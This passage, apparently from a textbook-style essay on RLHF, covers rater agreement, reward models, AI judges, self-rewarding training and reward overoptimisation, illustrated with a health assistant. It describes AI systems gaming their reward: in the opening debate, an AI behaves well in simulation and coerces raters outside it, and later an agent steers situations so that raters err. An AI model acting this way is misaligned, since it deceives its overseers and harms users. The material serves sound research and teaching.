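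The sceptic replies that a trillion varied examples might specify a concept such as happiness in every respect that matters, even if people can't define it. The other participant expects an AI to learn roughly that concept, but not to pursue it. Whenever ratings and happiness differ during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training favours an AI that pursues ratings. Once such an AI is powerful enough, it might lock the raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button.

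The sceptic objects that training would surely punish that. The reply is that training would punish the act in a simulation, where the real raters can still disapprove. An AI that understood the difference could behave well in the simulation and use the suits outside it. The sceptic concedes that safety then requires a delicate balance. The AI has to generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to "don't harm people", but not so far that it treats every lesson as a clue to what raters will approve.

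Whether errors stay local depends mainly on what the system can choose. A health assistant that answers one question at a time chooses its replies but not the questions. If raters overrate reassurance only when the question is about tiredness, and 2% of questions are, then the other 98% of answers need not be affected, as long as the reward model distinguishes questions about tiredness from the rest. Within the 2%, however, training will favour the most overrated replies. A bias that affects nearly every question, such as a liking for confident answers, is not confined in this way.

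An agent that can also choose its situations can bring about the cases in which raters are most wrong. It could do this by scheduling appointments, steering conversations and deciding which patients to see again. The reply that errors reduce value only where they occur is then not very reassuring, because the agent influences where they occur. This still does not establish Yudkowsky's conclusion, which also requires a system that maximises its ratings almost perfectly and can overcome any resistance. Turner's doubt about whether training produces systems that pursue their reward at all applies here too.

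## Turning ratings into a reward model, and replacing raters with AI judges

The builders of the health assistant now have thousands of comparisons and a human model for interpreting them, but they still need a single function that can score any answer. Before fitting one, they should measure how much their raters agree, because a model trained on the ratings can't be more predictable than the people who gave them.

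### How often raters agree

Developers often ask several people to compare the same pair of outputs, so that one person's quirks matter less. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports written by AI systems. At least three of them judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. The researchers had already removed the weaker reports, which made the choices harder.

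In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three raters each chose one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, compared with 6% for random guessing. Any two agreed about 57% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, this is about 0.4. Agreement was higher, at nearly 80%, on 300 prompts sampled from *TaP* (2025), a system for producing preference data.

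People also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They kept 74% of the preferences they had first rated "much better", but only 59% of those rated "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

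Some published figures look far better, partly because of filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report an agreement of 0.89 on a similar scale for more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three scores closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If five raters give −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the final label is 2, and the filter discards the scores of the two raters who preferred the other answer. It therefore removes sincere minority views along with careless ratings.

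Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If two raters agree 70% of the time, a model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single rater's choice at most 82% of the time. That falls to 70% if the raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reported that reward models usually peaked at 60–75% accuracy on new comparisons. Much of the shortfall from 100% may therefore have come from disagreement among raters, and the paper called for research on the true upper limits.

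### Merging different people into one score

What to do about disagreement depends on why the builders asked several people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters:

- *Extension*: they apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for.
- *Evidence*: they provide information about a fact, or about what a community thinks.
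- *Authority*: they represent the people affected, so their choice gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

Coyne recommends separating the dimensions on which answers are rated and collecting ratings for each in its own way. Whether two medicines are safe together is a question of fact, so a majority vote among pharmacists helps cancel individual mistakes. How blunt an answer should be is partly a matter of taste. If the builders want to know what users like, they need to know how raters disagree, and a majority vote discards that information. How much risk a treatment may carry is arguably a question for people with authority.

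Real projects often mix the roles. The InstructGPT team wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify speech sensitive for different groups, which suggests they wanted knowledge they lacked.

A single score per answer can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose three raters rank three replies to the tired user:

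| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Blood test | Sleep advice | Supplements |
| Bob | Sleep advice | Supplements | Blood test |
| Carl | Supplements | Blood test | Sleep advice |

Two of the three raters prefer the blood test to sleep advice, two prefer sleep advice to supplements, and two prefer supplements to the blood test. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, because the first two require the blood test to score higher than supplements and the third requires the opposite. The Bradley-Terry model fits these data best by giving all three replies the same score, which makes the raters look indifferent. If three people ranked three answers at random, a cycle like this would occur 5.6% of the time.

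A minority's preference can nearly disappear from the assistant's answers even when raters' preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. The fitted scores then differ by 0.41 points, the same gap as if every rater were undecided but leaned slightly towards the short answer. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy under the RLHF objective gives the short answer 98% of the time and the detailed one 2% of the time.

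*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that RLHF with a single reward can't capture such mixed preferences. It adds that companies narrow the range of preferences further when they hire similar raters to reduce noise. One remedy is to give the reward model some information about the user, so that it could score the detailed answer higher for people who have asked for detail. This doesn't help users the assistant knows nothing about.

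### Fitting the scores

To fit the reward model, the builders adjust its parameters $\phi$ to reduce the average of

$$\log\Big(1+e^{\,r_\phi(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})-r_\phi(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\Big)$$

over all the comparisons. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the sum. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the pair adds only 0.13, but if it trails by two points, the pair adds 2.13. The choices that the model finds most surprising therefore have the most influence on the fit. Some of those are valuable corrections and others are misclicks.

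Builders normally hold back some comparisons and measure the reward model's accuracy as the share in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. This figure averages easy and hard cases, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' scores follow human ratings less closely when answers are similar in quality or people disagree about them. Such comparisons probably become more common as an assistant improves, because it stops producing obviously bad answers.

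### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Lambert and Calandra called the broader problem *objective mismatch*. The term comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning in which a system learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better plans. In RLHF, developers fit the reward model to comparisons, train the policy on the reward model's scores, and evaluate the result with other tests. They tend to assume that progress at one of these stages brings progress at the others. One of Lambert and Calandra's examples is a version of Llama 2 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program.

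Accuracy, like other averages over a fixed set of answers, barely changes when an error is rare, even if training later makes that error common. Suppose one in a thousand of the health assistant's answers recommends a dangerous dose of iron. The reward model ranks all other answers correctly, with nearly equal scores, but scores the dangerous answer one point above them. If the builders test the model on random pairs of the assistant's answers, the dangerous one appears in about one pair in 500, so the model's accuracy is 99.8%. Yet with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the policy that solves the RLHF objective exactly would give the dangerous answer 96% of the time.

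An accurate reward model can also fail by teaching the policy hardly anything. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to *reward variance*, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

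Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a reward model could rank every answer perfectly with score differences so small that training is slow. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance in the reward model's scores. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, this minimum time rises tenfold.

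The researchers tested the theory on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a large reward model as the gold reward, treating its scores as the truth. They trained five proxies on its preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also compressed the gold reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows some of these reward models after the researchers put them on a common scale.

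| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the reward models, the early gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

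These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Accuracy still matters in the longer run, because training on an inaccurate proxy stops helping sooner and may start to do harm. Razin and colleagues also show that variance depends on the policy. A reward model that separates one assistant's typical answers well may give nearly the same score to all of another assistant's typical answers.

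Developers run into this problem when they choose a reward model from a public ranking. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. They then checked whether a high score predicts good results in use.

How well benchmark scores predicted performance depended on how the reward model was used. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model selects one, without further training. Across 113 reward models, a model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected from 16 candidates.

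For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was mostly useful for identifying bad reward models. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 different reward models. Those that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, as long as they came from the same line of models as the policy and had learned from the same kind of prompts. When either condition wasn't met, results dropped sharply, and several of the highest scorers hardly helped. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. A company with a health assistant could also train small trial policies with two or three candidate reward models and have doctors compare the answers.

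### What a reward model has learned to reward

Accuracy also reveals little about why a reward model prefers one answer to another. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) propose three measures that reveal more. They applied these measures to an open-source reward model and a popular dataset of 160,800 comparisons in which raters judged how helpful and harmless answers were.

*Feature imprint* measures how many points a quality adds to the score. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended targets, and the rest were features that the model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. A regression then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

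$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the prompt, and $\beta_\tau$ is the imprint. Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so eloquent writing still received a higher reward.

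*Alignment resistance* is the share of comparisons on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the human rejected. It was 26% on data that the model had trained on. An earlier version, trained only on other datasets, had disagreed with the raters on 43% of comparisons. The new training corrected many of those cases, but it also created new disagreements on 8% of all comparisons.

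*Alignment robustness* measures whether the reward model's preferences stay the same when the style of the answers changes. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. For example, if the rewording made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%.

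GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs, and the researchers often couldn't tell them apart either. Many of the disagreements may be over near-ties, so the 26% is not simply an error rate. For a health assistant, the measure of imprint is probably the most useful of the three. The assistant's builders could label answers for "recommends an appropriate test" and "sounds reassuring", and check which of the two earns more points.

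### The links that an AI judge adds

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers now have a language model compare the answers. In *constitutional AI*, people write a list of principles and a model judges which answer follows them better. A *rubric* is more specific and lists the points that a good answer to a particular question should cover. In the health assistant's chain, the rating gives way to three new items:

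a well-informed judgement → a written principle or rubric → the judge's reading of it → the judge's score → the trained policy

If the builders train a separate reward model on the AI judge's choices, which saves computing power, they add yet another link.

The principle given to an AI judge can leave out something a doctor would know, as "Do not alarm users unnecessarily" leaves out when alarm is necessary. The judge can also misread the principle, for instance by treating any mention of a blood test as alarming. Even when the judge reads the principle correctly, its scores may not separate better answers from worse ones, as when it gives nearly every answer 8 out of 10.

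Coyne notes that the principles extend the designers' judgement, while the judge draws on its training data for what words such as "harmful" mean. Builders can read and debate the principles, but the meanings the judge has learned are much harder to inspect. Even if the company had a representative group of patients write the principles, as a variant called collective constitutional AI does, the judge's interpretation would still depend on its training data.

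Rubrics make the judge's task more concrete. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric for each research question. A judge gives an answer a mark $v_k$ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and the total is an average with weights $w_k$:

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for the tired user has two criteria, suitable tests and a reassuring tone. The reply with the blood test gets 0.9 for tests and 0.5 for tone, and the reply with the list of supplements gets 0.2 and 1. If tests have three times the weight of tone, the blood test reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.40. If the weights are reversed, the supplements reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.60. The judge has read both replies correctly in each case, and the weights alone decide which one training favours.

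Lv and colleagues trained the rubric writer on more than 5,000 questions, each with two reports that the experts had compared. It earned a point if its rubric gave the preferred report the higher total, and lost a point if it didn't. An AI judge also awarded points for coherence and completeness. On new questions, the resulting rubrics matched the experts' preferences better than generic rubrics or those from a model without this training. AI research assistants trained on the rubrics did considerably better on a public benchmark.

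This approach applies limited expert judgement to many new questions, which seems a good use of it. But a rubric can give the right report the higher score for a bad reason. If the experts usually preferred the longer report, a rubric that rewards length would match their choices as often as one that rewards thoroughness. AI judges also scored the public benchmark, so part of the improvement could reflect preferences they share with the judge used in training.

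### Cheaper and more consistent, with shared mistakes

According to Coyne, AI feedback costs much less than human feedback, and early studies found that it worked about as well or better on benchmarks. It still costs money to run. Lv and colleagues ran their judge on a cluster of 192 graphics processors, while the research assistants themselves trained on 32. An AI judge saves the most when it replaces experts, as it would for medical advice.

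AI judges are also more consistent than people. In *TaP*, different AI models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Agreement between people and AI models ranged from around 80% to 90%. *TaP* concludes that AI annotations reliably reflect human preferences, which may be true for the kind of prompts it sampled.

High agreement between judges is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. Suppose three human raters each misjudge 20% of answers, independently of one another. Their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and with five raters this falls to 5.8%. Suppose instead that AI judges misjudge only 10% of answers, but all misjudge the same ones. Their majority is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many judges the builders add. Consistent mistakes are also worse for training, because the policy can learn them.

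Some evidence suggests that AI models share judgements that differ from people's. Revel and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's preferences with those of the reward model, which other developers had trained independently. Where the reward model had agreed with the human both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human in 86% of the cases where it had a preference. That share was only 34% where the reward model had disagreed with the human both times.

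So two independent models tended to disagree with the raters on the same pairs. The models might share a mistake, or they might both be right and the raters careless. Ratings alone can't show which, because their own accuracy is in question. For medical advice, a builder could check a sample of these pairs against clinical guidelines or patients' test results.

AI judges can also favour writing that resembles their own. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. If a health assistant's judge comes from the same model as the assistant, it may mark down a doctor's terse reply partly because the wording differs from its own. A judge from another company might reduce this bias, although models trained on similar text could still share other mistakes.

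People and AI judges can usefully divide the work of rating, because a model trained on the medical literature still lacks information about what a particular user values. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that leading AI companies were still hiring human specialists to rate answers, even though they had access to the strongest models.

### Models that judge their own answers

*Self-rewarding* training removes the outside judge. In each round, a model writes several answers to each of a set of prompts, judges them itself and trains on its own preferences. The improved model then writes and judges the answers for the next round. This can work because judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so a model may recognise a mistake it would have made. The training can also bring out medical knowledge that the model has but doesn't always use.

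Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give what they describe as the first rigorous guarantee for this kind of training. They use a simplified form of self-judgement, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model would give it:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the health assistant answers the tired user with supplements 50% of the time, a blood test 30% and sleep advice 20%. With a KL penalty of weight 1 and perfect training, each round squares the three probabilities and rescales them so they add up to 100%.

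| Round | Supplements | Blood test | Sleep advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The assistant has become very sure of the answer it already preferred. If it had initially ranked the blood test first, the same process would have made it just as sure of the blood test.

The theorem covers the more realistic case where the model trains on a limited number of its own answers. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, it guarantees with high probability that

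$$u_T\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here $u_T$ is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the initial model was, as the average of one divided by the probability of its favourite answer. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee requires that

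- the best policy for the training objective is among those that the model can represent;
- the KL penalty is weak, with a weight of at most about $1/\sqrt n$;
- the probability of the favourite answer never falls below some $c>0$, for any prompt in any round;
- the favourite always leads the runner-up, by at least $\gamma>0$ in log-probability.

The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding training overcomes a poor start, and they show that a single round can't do so reliably. But the shrinking term reflects the initial model's uncertainty, and the model's opinions can remain unchanged, as the example shows. The theorem therefore limits only how unsure the model remains of its own favourite answer, and contains no measure of human preferences or health. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are not meant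 to fit an external preference.

The conditions are also harder to meet for long answers than for short ones. If a model chooses each word of its favourite 200-word answer with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. $c$ can't be larger than that, so, leaving the other factors aside, each round would need more than a billion examples before the limit fell below 100%. The guarantee also doesn't directly cover systems that write out a judgement of each answer, since those judgements may draw on knowledge that the answer's probability doesn't reflect.

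Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that the gap in true reward between a trained policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. They assume that the true reward is available during training, that it is a weighted sum of known features, and that the prompts cover those features well enough. Their result therefore applies only to the last link of the chain, and the builders of a health assistant would first have to obtain the true reward.

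In self-rewarding training, no new information about the user enters the chain after the first round, so the model's picture of what is good for her can't improve beyond the information it already had. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that uncertainty can grow when AI models evaluate AI models, unless people or real tasks provide an anchor. For the tired user, a blood test result would be such an anchor. If the assistant had confidently recommended supplements and the test showed anaemia, training on that case would correct a mistake that more rounds of self-judgement might only have reinforced.

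## Optimising the policy and knowing when to stop

Once they have a reward model, the builders of the health assistant can train the policy to score well on it. They have to decide how strong to make the KL penalty and when to stop. If they stop too early, the assistant learns little from the ratings they paid for. If they train for too long, its scores keep rising while its advice gets worse.

### How training multiplies a rare error

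The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by a team at Apple, uses it to work out what a flawed reward does to the trained policy. The policy that solves the objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

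As before, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, $\tilde r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $Z(x)$ is the average of the exponential over the reference policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. Statisticians call $\pi_\beta$ a *tilted* distribution because it shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds relative to other answers by 1.6 when $\beta = 2$ and by 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

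The dangerous dose of iron mentioned earlier illustrates this. Suppose the assistant can give the tired user one of three answers. Recommending a list of supplements is worth 0 to her, a blood test is worth 1, and the iron is worth −5. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the iron a 4. Before training, the assistant recommends the iron once in a thousand replies.

| KL penalty | Supplements | Blood test | Iron | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
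|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.0% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 70.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 57.3% | 38.8% | 3.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 56.8% | 2.55 | −2.56 |

A penalty of 2 helps the user a little, a penalty of 1 leaves her where she began, and a penalty of 0.5 leaves her much worse off. The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. The best penalty for her is about 1.5, and even that brings the true reward to only 0.26.

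The Apple paper gives a formula for the change in true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(r^*,\,w\big),\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the average true reward after training minus the average before. $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is the covariance over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. The weight $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Training therefore raises the average true reward if the answers it makes more common tend to be the better ones. With a penalty of 2, the weights are 0.88 for the supplements, 1.45 for the blood test and 6.5 for the iron.

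In this example, the two rewards start with a correlation of 0.78, but the formula depends on how the true reward varies with the exponential of the score. When the penalty is strong, the exponential is nearly a straight line, so the ordinary correlation is a good guide to the first gains. As the penalty weakens, the highest scores dominate the exponential, and here the worst answer has the highest score.

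The damage also grows quickly as the penalty falls. Training on the true reward would give the user 0.29, 0.40 and 0.65 at penalties of 2, 1 and 0.5, so the loss from using the proxy is 0.03, 0.21 and 3.21. The Apple researchers trace this growth to the exponential of the error divided by the penalty. The reward model overrates the iron by 9 points, which makes its odds 90 times higher than under the true reward at a penalty of 2, 8,100 times higher at 1 and 66 million times higher at 0.5.

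Because the covariance involves only the reference policy's answers, builders can estimate the effect of each penalty before they train anything. They need a sample of these answers, with the proxy's score and a trusted assessment for each, perhaps from doctors. The Apple team usually needed fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt to estimate the gain in a reward they could compute directly, though weak penalties required more.

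Such an estimate is weakest for rare errors. A sample of 1,000 answers would contain no iron 37% of the time. In that case, the builders would predict a true reward of 0.65 at a penalty of 0.5, when the real figure is −2.56.

### Experiments with a gold reward

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured overoptimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or by choosing the best-scoring of $N$ answers, and measured how the gold reward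 changed.

In both cases it rose and later fell. The curves followed simple formulas in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward, $a$ sets how fast it rises at first, and $b$ sets how soon errors begin to reduce it. Each method has its own values of $a$ and $b$. For best-of-$N$, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. A better reward model that halved $b$ would therefore double the maximum gain, and the policy could move four times as far in KL divergence before gold reward declined. The researchers chose the best-of-$N$ formula from data up to $N=1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction at $N=60{,}000$.

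Some of their other results bear directly on when to stop:

- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little.
- A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.
- Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$N$ to get the same gain, so a safe amount for one method isn't a safe amount for the other.
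- A KL penalty worked like stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

They also considered whether ordinary noise could explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward, the gold reward would rise half as fast as the proxy but never fall. This kind of noise alone therefore cannot explain the result.

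*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the curve to methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It found that these methods overoptimise too. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those win rates.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain is at most

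$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3 standard deviations. A million comparisons support a divergence of 9.9 and a gain of at most 4.5. A hundred times as much data thus raises the ceiling by 37%, and the builders should let the policy move less than twice as far.

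Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, as the theory predicts. This fitted better than a plain logarithm for the two larger proxy sizes and about equally well for the smallest. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy, and did not test human raters.

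Their theory also suggests why the true reward falls. The proxy in their proofs gives each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so an answer the comparisons provide no information about gets an average score. Optimising such a proxy can stop helping, but on average it can't make things worse. By contrast, the reward model that gave the iron a 4 was confident about an answer of a kind that had almost never appeared in its training data.

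*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that the best possible gain grows exactly with the square root of the divergence only if the rewards follow a bell curve. Researchers had often assumed that this relationship held generally. The Apple team computed the real limit for two tasks, summarising posts and answering safely. Three common training methods fell well short of it. Best-of-$N$ came close everywhere, but at the largest divergence it had to write nearly 10,000 answers for every question.

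### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that this penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Enormous errors are then rare but not vanishingly rare.

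A policy can exploit such errors by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with a huge error. Say it gives answers overrated by at least $t$ points with probability $10/t$. This adds at least 10 points to its average score. The cost in divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{P(\text{error}>t)}$$

where $P(\text{error}>t)$ is how often the reference policy gives such answers. The table compares a heavy tail, where this probability is $t^{-3}$, with a light one, where it is $e^{-t}$.

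| Size of the error | How often the policy uses it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 reply in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 reply in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can gain its 10 points with almost no penalty by exploiting larger and rarer errors. Its other replies don't change, so users are no better off than with the untrained model. If the tail is light, the penalty stays near 10 however the policy gains the points.

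Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. Both conditions on the errors matter. The iron example has only three possible scores, so it has no heavy tail, yet the true reward collapses because the one large error falls on the worst answer.

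To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. The scores of ordinary text looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated. The highest-scoring string they found was only 1.9 points above a normal reply, and a language model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02 points. Their search could not cover every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The researchers think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of the true reward, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

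Capping the reward rules out heavy tails, but it may also make the worst outcomes count for too little, as in the earlier self-driving car example.

### A penalty that comes with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

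KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. If an answer becomes a million times more common, each reply that uses it counts as 13.8 in the KL average and a million in the chi-squared average. In the heavy-tailed case above, where the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003, the chi-squared divergence rose from 100,000 to 100 million.

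They prove that for any policy that gives only answers the reference policy could also give,

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]}{\sigma^*}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\tilde r]}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^*$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the reference policy's answers, and $\rho$, which must be positive, is the correlation between the two rewards over the same answers. The left side is the gain in true reward. The right side is the gain in proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the penalty shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. For the three answers to the tired user, the bound is as follows.

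| KL penalty used in training | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.08 | at least +0.05 | +0.06 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.70 | at least −0.002 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | 3.44 | 322 | at least −3.16 | −2.75 |

The guarantee is very tight here, and the builders can use it as a stopping rule by ending training once the right side of the inequality stops rising. But the rule depends on the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which an audit can badly misestimate. If none of the sampled answers include the iron, the two rewards agree on the whole sample. The correlation then appears to be exactly 1, the penalty in the inequality disappears, and the rule permits any amount of training.

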